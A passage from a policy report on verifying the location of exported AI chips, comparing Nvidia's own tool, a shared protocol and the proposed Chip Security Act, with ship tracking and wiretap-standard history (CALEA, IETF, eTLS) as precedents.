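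The requirement will work best against a neocloud that installs its chips and later sells them on, because Nvidia would see the chips stop reporting. It is less useful against a front company that never installs its chips, unless Nvidia compares its sales records with the list of enrolled chips and investigates any that are missing.

### What regulators gain and lose with separate tools

Letting each company use its own tool saves regulators time. Nvidia could make Fleet Intelligence a condition of sale without waiting for a new law or for its competitors to agree. It also controls the firmware and the certificates for its chips' keys. Because Nvidia dominates the market, its decision alone could cover most of the chips that BIS worries about. Other companies have made their own arrangements. Google, for example, already tracks the location of its chips, according to Reuters.

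Using several tools also protects against a shared mistake. If every manufacturer used the same faulty signing code, someone who found the flaw could undermine all their location checks. Different products may also need different methods. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one in which machines regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group together. This method suits a large cluster better than a single server, and a standard that allowed only timing checks might exclude it.

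The main disadvantage is that a regulator has to rely on a company that profits from selling the chips. Nvidia writes the firmware, supplies the reference values, runs the service that checks them and decides which customers have to take part. It may do all of this honestly. So far, BIS is only known to have used the results in audits. The Volkswagen case showed the danger of letting a manufacturer both program a device and define what counts as normal. CSET's proposal would remove part of this conflict of interest by having a third party control the landmarks and the results, although the manufacturer would still write the firmware.

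Separate tools also make results hard to compare. One manufacturer might report a chip as "verified" after receiving a signed reply within 5 milliseconds, and another after looking up the server's internet address, but only the first result would be difficult to fake. BIS could solve this by requiring every tool to meet the same level of accuracy and key protection, without standardising any messages. CSET's four criteria are a start, but they would need numerical thresholds before a company could test its product against them.

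Customers lose some privacy when location is part of a larger monitoring service. A timing check by itself shows only a chip's approximate region and not what it is computing, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the proposed Chip Security Act, points out. But Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia data on how heavily customers use their GPUs, and keeps it for 365 days by default. A company that designs its own accelerators, or competes with another Nvidia customer, might accept a location check but not want to share its usage data. A separate protocol for location would let it share only the location.

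### What a shared protocol would have to specify

**Message format.** The protocol would have to define the random number, the signed reply and the record that the landmark keeps. Much of this already exists in the Internet Engineering Task Force's Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711, published in 2025), a format for signed statements by devices that includes a location field. But the device fills in that field itself, typically from satellite positioning. A timing protocol would need fields for the landmark's identity and the round-trip time, both signed by the landmark. It should also limit how long the chip can take to produce its signature, because a 10-millisecond delay would add 1,500 kilometres to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be.

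Each manufacturer would certify its chips' public keys. The verifier would need to know which manufacturers to trust, and would need a list of where each chip should be and a way to update it after a sale. If a key leaked, the manufacturer or the verifier would have to revoke it. These choices should be agreed on first because they are the hardest to change. An operator can reprogram a landmark in a day, and a manufacturer can often update firmware, but a chip sold without a well-protected key will probably never have one.

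The protocol would have to specify how precisely operators must know each landmark's position, how they should test its timer and who may run it. The landmarks do not need synchronised clocks, since each one times its own messages from start to finish. The protocol should also specify whether to assume the speed of light in fibre or in vacuum, because the choice changes the area of the circle by a factor of 2.25. Otherwise, two verifiers could reach different conclusions from the same reply.

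More frequent checks leave less time for an owner to move a chip unnoticed. Even daily checks would use little data. If five landmarks each tested 20 million chips once a day and each exchange took a kilobyte, the total would be 100 gigabytes a day, or about 1,200 exchanges a second. Missed replies would be a greater burden. If 1 per cent of those chips were offline for ordinary reasons on a given day, the verifier would have 200,000 missing chips to explain. Allowing chips to miss checks for two weeks, for example, would remove most of these cases, but it would also give a smuggler two weeks to move a chip before the verifier investigated.

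A regulator may only need to know whether a chip is in a permitted country, so the verifier could keep the detailed timings private and report only a yes or no. The protocol would have to specify who can see the timings, how long anyone may keep them and when an investigator can ask for more detail. This would be especially important if several governments used the system, since a full list of chip locations would show where each country's largest data centres are.

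Accelerator makers could agree on all of this without redesigning the links between their chips, so the consortia that write interconnect standards need not be involved. The bodies behind the existing attestation standards would be a more natural choice. CSET's plan to try several methods first would let engineers learn which timings are realistic before anyone wrote them into a standard. But the third party would then have to connect to a different tool for each manufacturer. There are only a few large manufacturers, so this would be inconvenient but wouldn't justify a delay.

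### Ship tracking as a precedent

Governments have made an open location standard compulsory for ships. Under the Automatic Identification System (AIS), ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, and large ships do so every 2 to 10 seconds while under way. The International Telecommunication Union published the technical standard in 1998, and any manufacturer can build equipment from it. In 2000 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, added AIS to the main treaty on safety at sea. By the end of 2004 the treaty required it on all passenger ships, on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage making international voyages, and on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic routes.

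The treaty made AIS compulsory, and the standard ensured that all ships could receive one another's messages. Ships need this compatibility to avoid collisions, so crews have their own reason to leave the equipment on, much as data-centre operators may keep Fleet Intelligence running because it warns them about failing GPUs. AI chips don't have to receive one another's locations, so a common message format would be less useful for them.

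Ships report their own positions over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and the messages carry no signature. In 2014 Balduzzi, Pasta and Wilhoit showed in *A Security Evaluation of AIS* that an outsider could broadcast messages for ships that did not exist. In June 2021 false AIS data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both in port in Odesa. That year the researcher Bjorn Bergman identified false tracks for almost 100 warships, partly by checking satellite images of their reported positions.

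Missing signals are far more common. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022), Welch and colleagues looked for gaps in fishing vessels' AIS records that poor reception was unlikely to explain. They found more than 55,000 suspected cases of crews switching AIS off between 2017 and 2019, which hid almost 5 million hours of activity, up to 6 per cent of the total. Some crews may have had legitimate reasons, since international guidelines let a captain switch AIS off if leaving it on would put the ship in danger, for example from pirates.

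*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, a 2024 study by Paolo and colleagues, used satellite radar to find ships whether or not they were broadcasting. It found that public tracking systems missed about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels and between 21 and 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels. Many of the missing vessels had broken no rule, because the treaty exempts small ships and leaves most fishing vessels to national law. Even a widely adopted standard can miss many vessels if it covers only some of them and some of those don't broadcast.

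A chip protocol could avoid the worst weakness of AIS by requiring signatures and timing replies from the start. Adding them later would be difficult, as it has been for AIS, because new equipment has to work with everything already installed. But no protocol can make a chip reply. Governments have had to decide how to treat ships that stop transmitting. In 2020 the US government advised shipping companies, banks and insurers to treat an unexplained AIS gap as a possible sign of sanctions evasion. Ships also have to enter port eventually, where officials can board them, but a smuggled chip can stay in one building for its whole working life. Enforcement would therefore depend on penalties for the last known owner, such as losing the right to buy more chips.

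## Is a mechanism easier to require from one chipmaker or through a standard?

A dominant chipmaker can add a mechanism to its own products faster than a consortium can agree on one, but that doesn't cover other companies' chips, and the chipmaker may change its mind. A standard can reach many companies, but they are free to ignore it. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that was close to passing in early December 2026, would instead place the same duty on everyone who exports advanced AI chips, without naming a technical standard.

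### Relying on Nvidia

A single company can act quickly. Martin reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced both a requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence and a plan to apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide.

This route is weak because Nvidia's cooperation has varied. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar chip-export measure from the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the next defence bill. Two months later Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to testify to the Senate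 Banking Committee. The timing suggests that Nvidia cooperates most when Congress is about to act. If so, a government that gave up on legislation and relied on a voluntary agreement would lose much of its bargaining power.

A voluntary arrangement also leaves important judgements to the seller. Senators asked Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, that Nvidia would keep investigating, and that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also told the committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Even if true, his account of the sales describes what Nvidia believed about its customers,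 whereas a law could require evidence of where the chips are.

### What a standard adds

A company that adds a tracking mechanism by itself may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A standard could reduce this risk by covering Nvidia, AMD, start-ups, and the cloud companies that design their own accelerators, but only if the companies had to follow it. Three of Ultra Ethernet's nine original steering members could block a proposal, and members can leave a published feature out of their products.

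The duty to comply matters more here than the shared specification. If every exporter must have a location check by the same date, none loses sales to another for having one, even if each uses a different method. A shared specification would still help start-ups, which could implement a ready-made protocol instead of inventing their own, and BIS, which could compare results from different manufacturers.

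Neither a US law nor a US-led standard would protect these companies from foreign competitors. Huawei could still offer accelerators without a location check to buyers outside the United States. Other governments would have to require the same check on the chips they import, and some would have little reason to.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is one of three bills on chip exports that congressional leaders agreed to include in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment.

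Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, leads the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text for the defence bill in June 2026. It defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to keep the chips
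- periodic attestations by a US company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

In the second option, "attestation" means a statement by the company, which does not need a signature from the chip. This option suits cloud companies that run their own accelerators in foreign data centres, because a US company using it must show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The first two options need no new function in the chip. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, told the hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country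 it goes to". Under Huizenga's June text, Commerce could accept an inspector's visit instead.

The duty would cover data-centre AI chips exported to any foreign country, moved between foreign countries, or transferred within one. It would not apply to chips in the United States. The text excludes ordinary central processors and chips for network switches, so the duty would not cover a mechanism built into a UALink or Ethernet switch. Companies that only manufacture chips designed by others, such as TSMC, would have no duties under the mechanism requirements.

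The Commerce Department would choose the mechanisms, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could check where exported chips are and who owns them, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. It could also demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips.

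Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips the requirements didn't cover. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before granting the waiver.

A section on interpretation addresses the fear of kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Under that section, nothing in the law may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The law also may not be read as requiring location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These provisions are narrower than a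 ban, since Commerce would keep its other powers under export-control law. But Commerce could hardly use this law to require a cluster-size limit, because such a limit restricts what a chip can do.

### How the bill changed

Huizenga introduced a shorter and stricter bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. A draft substitute, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), followed in July. Huizenga then drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a version for that year's defence bill, but it did not become law. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

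The table compares three versions. The March wording comes from passages quoted by Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, but only as far as is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
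| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report suspected diversion or tampering | Commerce must impose it within 180 days | The final rule must include it, within one year | The final rule may include it |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them within two years of the study | It may require them | It may require them |

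Most of the changes weakened the bill, but the March version improved the reporting duty. The 2025 version required an exporter to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong. The March version required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A chip that stopped replying would therefore have triggered a report even if nobody knew where it was. The June version kept this wording but made reporting optional.

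The 2025 bill also directed Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. The June text mentions neither. Its follow-up studies would cover tamper prevention and any other method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

Rehman wants stricter rules and points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator with advance notice could hide the evidence. Rehman also objects that the record of chip locations is optional, because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman has no legal training, but both criticisms follow from the plain wording of the bill. Rehman attributes the longer deadlines to pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association (the US chipmakers' trade body), but this is only an assumption.

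By July 2026 Senate leaders planned to include the act in their version of the defence bill, despite "significant opposition in the tech industry", according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report on the senator's website. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and expected the bill's text within days. The wording in the bill may differ from Huizenga's June version.

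### Objections and replies

The most serious technical objection is that a mechanism meant for regulators might help attackers. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches would give hackers and hostile governments a way into important computer systems. The objection is strong against kill switches, because anyone who gained control of one could shut down many data centres at once. It is weaker against a signed reply to a timing test, which gives the person running the test no control over the chip. The June text reflects this difference. It cannot be read as a mandate for kill switches or anything else that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity, and it requires Commerce to examine whether stronger mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities.

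Foreign buyers may distrust the chips even if the mechanism is harmless. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied the allegation. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that a year later a Chinese embassy spokesperson condemned the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Such objections are partly political, but the 2025 episode shows that the prospect of a tracking law can hurt a company.

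Supporters reply that the alternative is continued smuggling. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, likewise presents the measures as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. A chipmaker might also accept some extra cost in return for easier licences. Huizenga's 2025 text suggested that better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries, and the June version would have Commerce recommend such changes.

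Another objection is that the technology isn't ready. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but it fits what Nvidia did soon afterwards with Fleet Intelligence. It weakens any claim by the largest manufacturer that it needs years of study first. It is much weaker evidence about a start-up with a few firmware engineers, which has a better case for wanting more time or a common protocol to copy.

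### Three ways to use a standard in law

A law can make a standard compulsory by citing it by name, as California did when it based its rules for on-board diagnostics on SAE's connector and fault codes. Everyone then builds to the same text, but that text may become outdated. US federal agencies have to cite a specific edition, so they must change the regulation to adopt a new one. Ultra Ethernet went from version 1.0 to 1.1 in 16 months, and a regulator might take about that long to write a rule citing version 1.0.

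**Treating compliance as sufficient.** The law presumes that a company following the standard has met the legal requirement, but allows another method if the company can show that the method works. The US wiretap law of 1994 gave telephone companies a similar option, as does the EU's AI Act for developers that follow its "harmonised standards". This approach gives small companies a predictable way to comply and leaves room for better methods. But the people who write the standard gain influence over what the law means in practice, so the regulator needs the power to reject a weak standard.

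The Chip Security Act mainly sets a result and leaves the method open. A company would have to show that nobody had diverted its chips, and Commerce could accept audits, timing checks or something new. The method can change without a new law, but the result needs a precise definition, which "significant confidence" does not provide.

Commerce could turn it into a number. Suppose an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen chips in a data centre that should hold 10,000. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing or have been replaced with fakes, the chance of finding at least one is about:

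1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

Commerce could therefore require any method to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 1 per cent of a customer's chips within a month. A yearly audit would fail because it would detect most losses too late. A daily timing check could pass if it reached nearly all the chips and somebody investigated those that didn't reply. Rehman's point about random inspections also matters, because an operator who knew the date could borrow chips to fill the gaps.

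A 1995 law requires US federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. Under White House guidance, these bodies should be open and balanced, with due process and a way to appeal. A consortium that reserves its top seats for certain companies might not qualify, although agencies may use other standards too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, could bring chipmakers, cloud companies and outside security experts together without putting any one manufacturer in charge.

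### Standards first or requirements first?

A company may have a good reason to ask for a standard before any legal duty, because an early rule could commit everyone to a poor method when several are still immature. But the request can also postpone the duty indefinitely, since the companies that would have to comply can slow down the committee writing the standard. The proposal is better judged by whether it has a deadline, and what happens if the committee misses it, than by the company's stated motives.

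The EU's AI Act shows the danger of a law relying on standards that aren't finished. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and the European standards bodies were supposed to finish the supporting standards well before then, but they fell behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules by up to 16 months, partly because the standards weren't ready. Companies could legally have complied without the standards, but in practice the law had come to depend on them.

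Huizenga's June text would require a study before any regulations. If the president signed the defence bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. But the requirement would apply only as far as it was consistent with the study's recommendations, so a report that recommended little could leave the law with little effect, even if Commerce met every deadline. The March version was better on this point because its requirement did not depend on such recommendations.

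If a new standards group started in January 2027 and worked at UALink's pace, it could publish a specification before the final rule was due, but products with new hardware would arrive too late for the first requirement. UALink ratified version 1.0 less than a year after its founding, and NAND Research forecast its first products 23 to 29 months after the founding. On that schedule, the new group's first products would arrive between December 2028 and June 2029. In any case, the first requirement has to use techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. A location protocol that needed only a firmware update could be ready sooner.

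The bill's later stage leaves more time. Commerce would finish its first study of stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could require them up to two years after that, so a standard started in 2027 could be ready well before the end of 2030. The research suggested for this stage resembles a standards committee's early work. It includes agreed definitions, updated descriptions of likely attacks, and shared ways to trace materials and data through a product's life.

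Legislation is slow too. If the act passes in December 2026 and Commerce uses the full year, the first requirement will come about 31 months after the bill's introduction, slightly longer than UALink was expected to take from its founding to products. Congress also weakened the bill, much as consortium members might weaken a standard. The law's advantage is that companies would have to obey whatever survived.

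Regulators would do better to require location checks first and later accept a standard as one way to comply. California similarly required diagnostics in cars several years before it introduced a common system. Until a shared protocol was ready, Nvidia could use its own tool and a smaller company could rely on audits.

This order would not work for flexHEG logs or cluster-size limits in clusters that mix chips from different companies, because no manufacturer could comply by itself. A government that wanted those mechanisms would need a common protocol before the duty took effect. It could set a deadline for the standard and name an agency to write one if the industry missed it.

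## What happened when governments wanted monitoring built into communications standards?

Governments have generally obtained wiretapping functions in telephone and internet networks when a law required them, even after a leading standards body refused to help. But more than 11 years after the US Congress passed its wiretap law, most landline telephone switches still lacked the functions. Hackers linked to the Chinese state later copied wiretap information from US carriers. In a third case, about encryption, network operators asked for monitoring without a law behind them.

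### The US wiretap law of 1994

In the early 1990s the FBI told Congress of 183 cases where new technology had prevented police from fully carrying out authorised surveillance. Some mobile networks could handle only a few wiretaps at once, and features such as call forwarding made calls harder to follow. Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The act required carriers to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and "call-identifying information", such as the numbers dialled, and deliver both to police with legal authorisation. Carriers also had to protect everyone else's privacy. Congress set aside $500 million to pay for changes to equipment installed by the start of 1995.

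Under the option mentioned in the previous section, a carrier that followed a published industry standard met its legal duty, and no police agency could dictate the design of equipment. Carriers that did not follow one risked fines of up to $10,000 a day. Anyone who thought the standard was deficient could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to change it.

A subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association wrote the standard, J-STD-025, between 1995 and 1997. The subcommittee negotiated at length with the FBI, and in July 1997 the mobile carriers' trade body told the FCC that the talks had reached an impasse. The standard came out in December 1997, ten months before carriers had to comply.

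The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the standard gave police too much information. It objected that the standard reported which antenna a mobile phone was using at the start and end of a call, and that police with permission to see only the addresses of data packets would also receive their contents. The FBI and the Justice Department wanted the standard to provide more, and asked for nine additional functions, known as the "punch list".

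In August 1999 the FCC kept both functions that the Center opposed and added six of the nine on the punch list, according to the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999). The table shows how much revenue five equipment manufacturers expected from each function. They expected $916 million from the original standard.

| Punch-list function | Expected revenue | FCC, 1999 | Appeals court, 2000 |
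|---|---|---|---|
| Digits dialled after a call connects | $121 million | Required | Sent back |
| Who joins, leaves or is on hold in a conference call | $64 million | Required | Sent back |
| Tones and messages the network sends, such as a busy signal | $57 million | Required | Sent back |
| The suspect's use of features such as call forwarding | $35 million | Required | Sent back |
| Content of conference calls the suspect sets up | $37 million | Required | Not challenged |
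| Timing data for matching numbers to calls | $20 million | Required | Not challenged |
| Changes to the suspect's phone features | $40 million | Rejected | |
| Confirmation that a wiretap is working | $37 million | Rejected | |
| A tone showing that the line to the police is open | $3 million | Rejected | |

Telephone companies and privacy groups sued the FCC together. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent four surveillance functions back to the FCC to reconsider. Congress had defined call-identifying information as signals that identify a call's "origin, direction, destination, or termination", and the FCC had not explained how a busy signal or a call-waiting tone identified any of these. The FCC had also overruled the industry's narrower definitions, which covered only telephone numbers, without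 showing what was wrong with them. Congress had given the industry "the first crack at developing standards", so the FCC needed a reason to change those standards.

The judges also faulted the FCC on cost and privacy. The FCC had called the expense "not so exorbitant" without explaining what level of expense would be exorbitant. Digits dialled after a call connects can include bank account numbers and passwords, yet the FCC wanted carriers to be able to supply them under a court order that requires much less evidence than a wiretap warrant.

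The court upheld the antenna function, partly because the industry's own standard already included it, so the cost objections did not apply. A monitoring function was easier to defend in court if the industry committee had already accepted it.

The telephone companies' victory was temporary. The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) gave a fuller explanation and required all four functions again. The new deadline for all six functions was 30 June 2002, nearly eight years after Congress passed the law.

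### What carriers installed

The US government spent more than $450 million on CALEA software, but the FBI estimated that carriers had activated it on only 10 to 20 per cent of landline switches. The estimates were about half for pre-1995 mobile switches and 90 per cent for newer ones. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2006) gives these figures, but the auditors could not confirm the activation estimates because carriers did not have to report which switches complied.

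The auditors blamed the landline delays mainly on the long legal fight over the standard. The FCC added to the delays by moving the deadline from October 1998 to June 2000, and then giving many carriers until 2002 and 2004. The FBI never asked a court to enforce the law. It bought software licences from the manufacturers, but carriers still had to switch the software on, and one asked for $170 million to do so.

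Meanwhile, suspects had moved to mobile phones. In 2004, 88 per cent of authorised wiretaps involved portable devices. One landline carrier reported that fewer than 1 per cent of its court orders over three years needed CALEA's features. Congress took back more than $40 million of the unspent money in 2007, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act by the Federal Bureau of Investigation*.

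Police valued the software where it worked. Carriers could start a wiretap from a central office instead of sending someone to the switch. But CALEA did not specify how carriers should deliver the data, so police had to buy equipment for several delivery methods. Carriers also charged about $2,200 for a wiretap with CALEA's features and about $250 for a traditional one. Some police agencies chose traditional wiretaps to save money.

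### Salt Typhoon

In 2024, US investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into American telephone networks. The group reached at least nine US carriers and dozens of companies abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

In a joint statement of November 2024, quoted by TechTarget, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered police requests, which can include wiretaps. The agencies said the hackers had also stolen customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

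Nextgov/FCW goes further, reporting that the hackers breached the systems in which several carriers kept wiretap requests. Neither account shows that the hackers entered the networks through these systems or used CALEA's functions to start their own wiretaps. The Record reports that they intercepted audio and text in some cases, but they may have done this by other means.

A foreign intelligence service could use the list of wiretap requests to learn which of its agents the FBI suspected, even if it could not start a wiretap itself. In 1999 the FCC had required carriers to ensure that no wiretap could start without legal authorisation and an employee's involvement, but a control on starting wiretaps does not stop an intruder from copying the list.

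CALEA was probably not the main cause of the intrusions. CISA (2025) describes overlapping Chinese activity against many kinds of infrastructure on several continents. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government received a warning about "perilous" weaknesses in the country's telephone networks four years before the article appeared. However, the law ensured that poorly protected networks contained especially sensitive information.

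In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA also requires carriers to protect this kind of information from hackers, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported the ruling. The FCC has since withdrawn the safeguards it adopted after the intrusions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz proposed a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary best practices instead (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Carriers must still make wiretapping possible, but much of the work of securing their networks may become voluntary.

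### The IETF's refusal

In 1999, as telephone calls were moving to the internet, some members of an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) group working on the equipment for these calls raised the possibility of adding wiretap functions. In an October email, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, the IETF's leaders asked its participants whether another body would do the work if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF could make the functions more secure by designing them itself.

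Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss whether the IETF should add wiretapping functions to its standards, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Few strongly supported adding them and many were opposed, but a sizeable share of the audience abstained in a show of hands. In May 2000 the IETF's leadership published RFC 2804, which said the organization would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards.

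IETF (2000) gives several reasons for not considering wiretapping requirements in its standards work. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so an international body was the wrong place to design for them. Wiretap functions would make protocols more complex, and complexity tends to create security flaws even when nobody is using the function. Operators could already copy much unencrypted traffic with ordinary diagnostic tools. The IETF also saw no engineering solution that would let operators read messages that the people communicating had encrypted well.

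The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was morally wrong, because its participants disagreed. It also wanted anyone who designed a wiretap function to publish it, so that experts could look for weaknesses.

Other organisations did the work, including the network equipment maker Cisco, which published its own design in October 2004. *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004) explains that after a carrier receives a court order, its staff enter the details into a separate "mediation device". This device tells a router near the suspect to copy the relevant packets, then converts the copies into the format that the local police use. Only that format has to vary by country, so every country can use the same connection to the router.

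The design thus offered a practical answer to the IETF's concern about differing laws. Fred Baker, who co-wrote Cisco's document describing it, had chaired the IETF when it adopted the wiretapping policy. The document appeared in the same series as the IETF's standards, but with a note that it was not a standard and that the IETF had not reviewed the design's security.

Mobile networks followed a more formal route. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards, maintains a wiretapping architecture that the European standards body ETSI also publishes. ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI) architecture and functions* (July 2026) covers 5G. National rules determine which of the architecture's functions each operator must have, according to the scope section of a 2021 version.

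In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. Industry bodies again worked with police on the standards. In its *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the FCC declined to step in unless someone filed a petition.

The IETF's refusal had a lasting technical effect because it kept wiretap functions out of IETF protocols. Cisco's wiretap design copies traffic inside the carrier's network and can supply the keys to encrypted messages only if the carrier has them. So if two people exchange keys privately, the police receive data they cannot read.

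### TLS 1.3 and the ETSI variant

The dispute over TLS 1.3 began with companies that wanted to monitor their own networks. TLS, which the IETF maintains, encrypts most web traffic. In older versions, the user's device could encrypt a secret with the server's long-term public key. A company could give the matching private key to its monitoring equipment, which could then decrypt traffic to the server, including traffic recorded earlier. Banks and other companies used this to find faults, detect attacks and keep records for regulators.

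The same method also let anyone who stole the private key decrypt recorded traffic. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, removed that method. The server and the user's device now normally create temporary keys for each connection and then delete them, which provides forward secrecy: stealing the server's long-term key does not expose past traffic.

Supporters of monitoring asked the IETF to provide an alternative. Its participants discussed the idea for more than a year but could not agree even to start work, according to an opponent's account in the mailing-list discussion *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*. The supporters took the idea to ETSI, which published a variant called Enterprise TLS (eTLS) in October 2018. ETSI (2018) said that it "was created by industry, for industry".

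With eTLS, the server uses the same key pair for many connections instead of a new one each time, and the company can give a copy of the private key to its monitoring equipment. The messages otherwise follow TLS 1.3, so an ordinary browser can connect without changes. The server is supposed to notify the browser that monitoring is possible, but the specification allows it to omit this notice in "some essential circumstances" (Popov, 2018, *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*).

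The digital rights group EFF objected that removing forward secrecy could make data breaches much worse. The IETF complained formally to ETSI, mainly because the name eTLS implied that the protocol was part of the TLS family. ETSI later renamed it Enterprise Transport Security, the name used in its *Middlebox Security Protocol* (2019).

There appear to be no public figures on how many companies adopted the variant. Outsiders would struggle to count them, because most of its intended uses are inside private networks. But its supporters did not change the main standard. The IETF draft *TLS/DTLS 1.3 IoT Profiles* (May 2026) confirms that TLS 1.3 still does not support the old method.

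### Law, membership and buyers

Legal backing best explains whether monitoring functions reached the networks. Carriers in many countries needed wiretap equipment to obey the law, so manufacturers had customers for it whatever the IETF decided. ETSI's variant had a published specification and support from industry, but companies were free to ignore it. They were also free to ignore the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that US officials promoted in the 1990s but few private buyers wanted.

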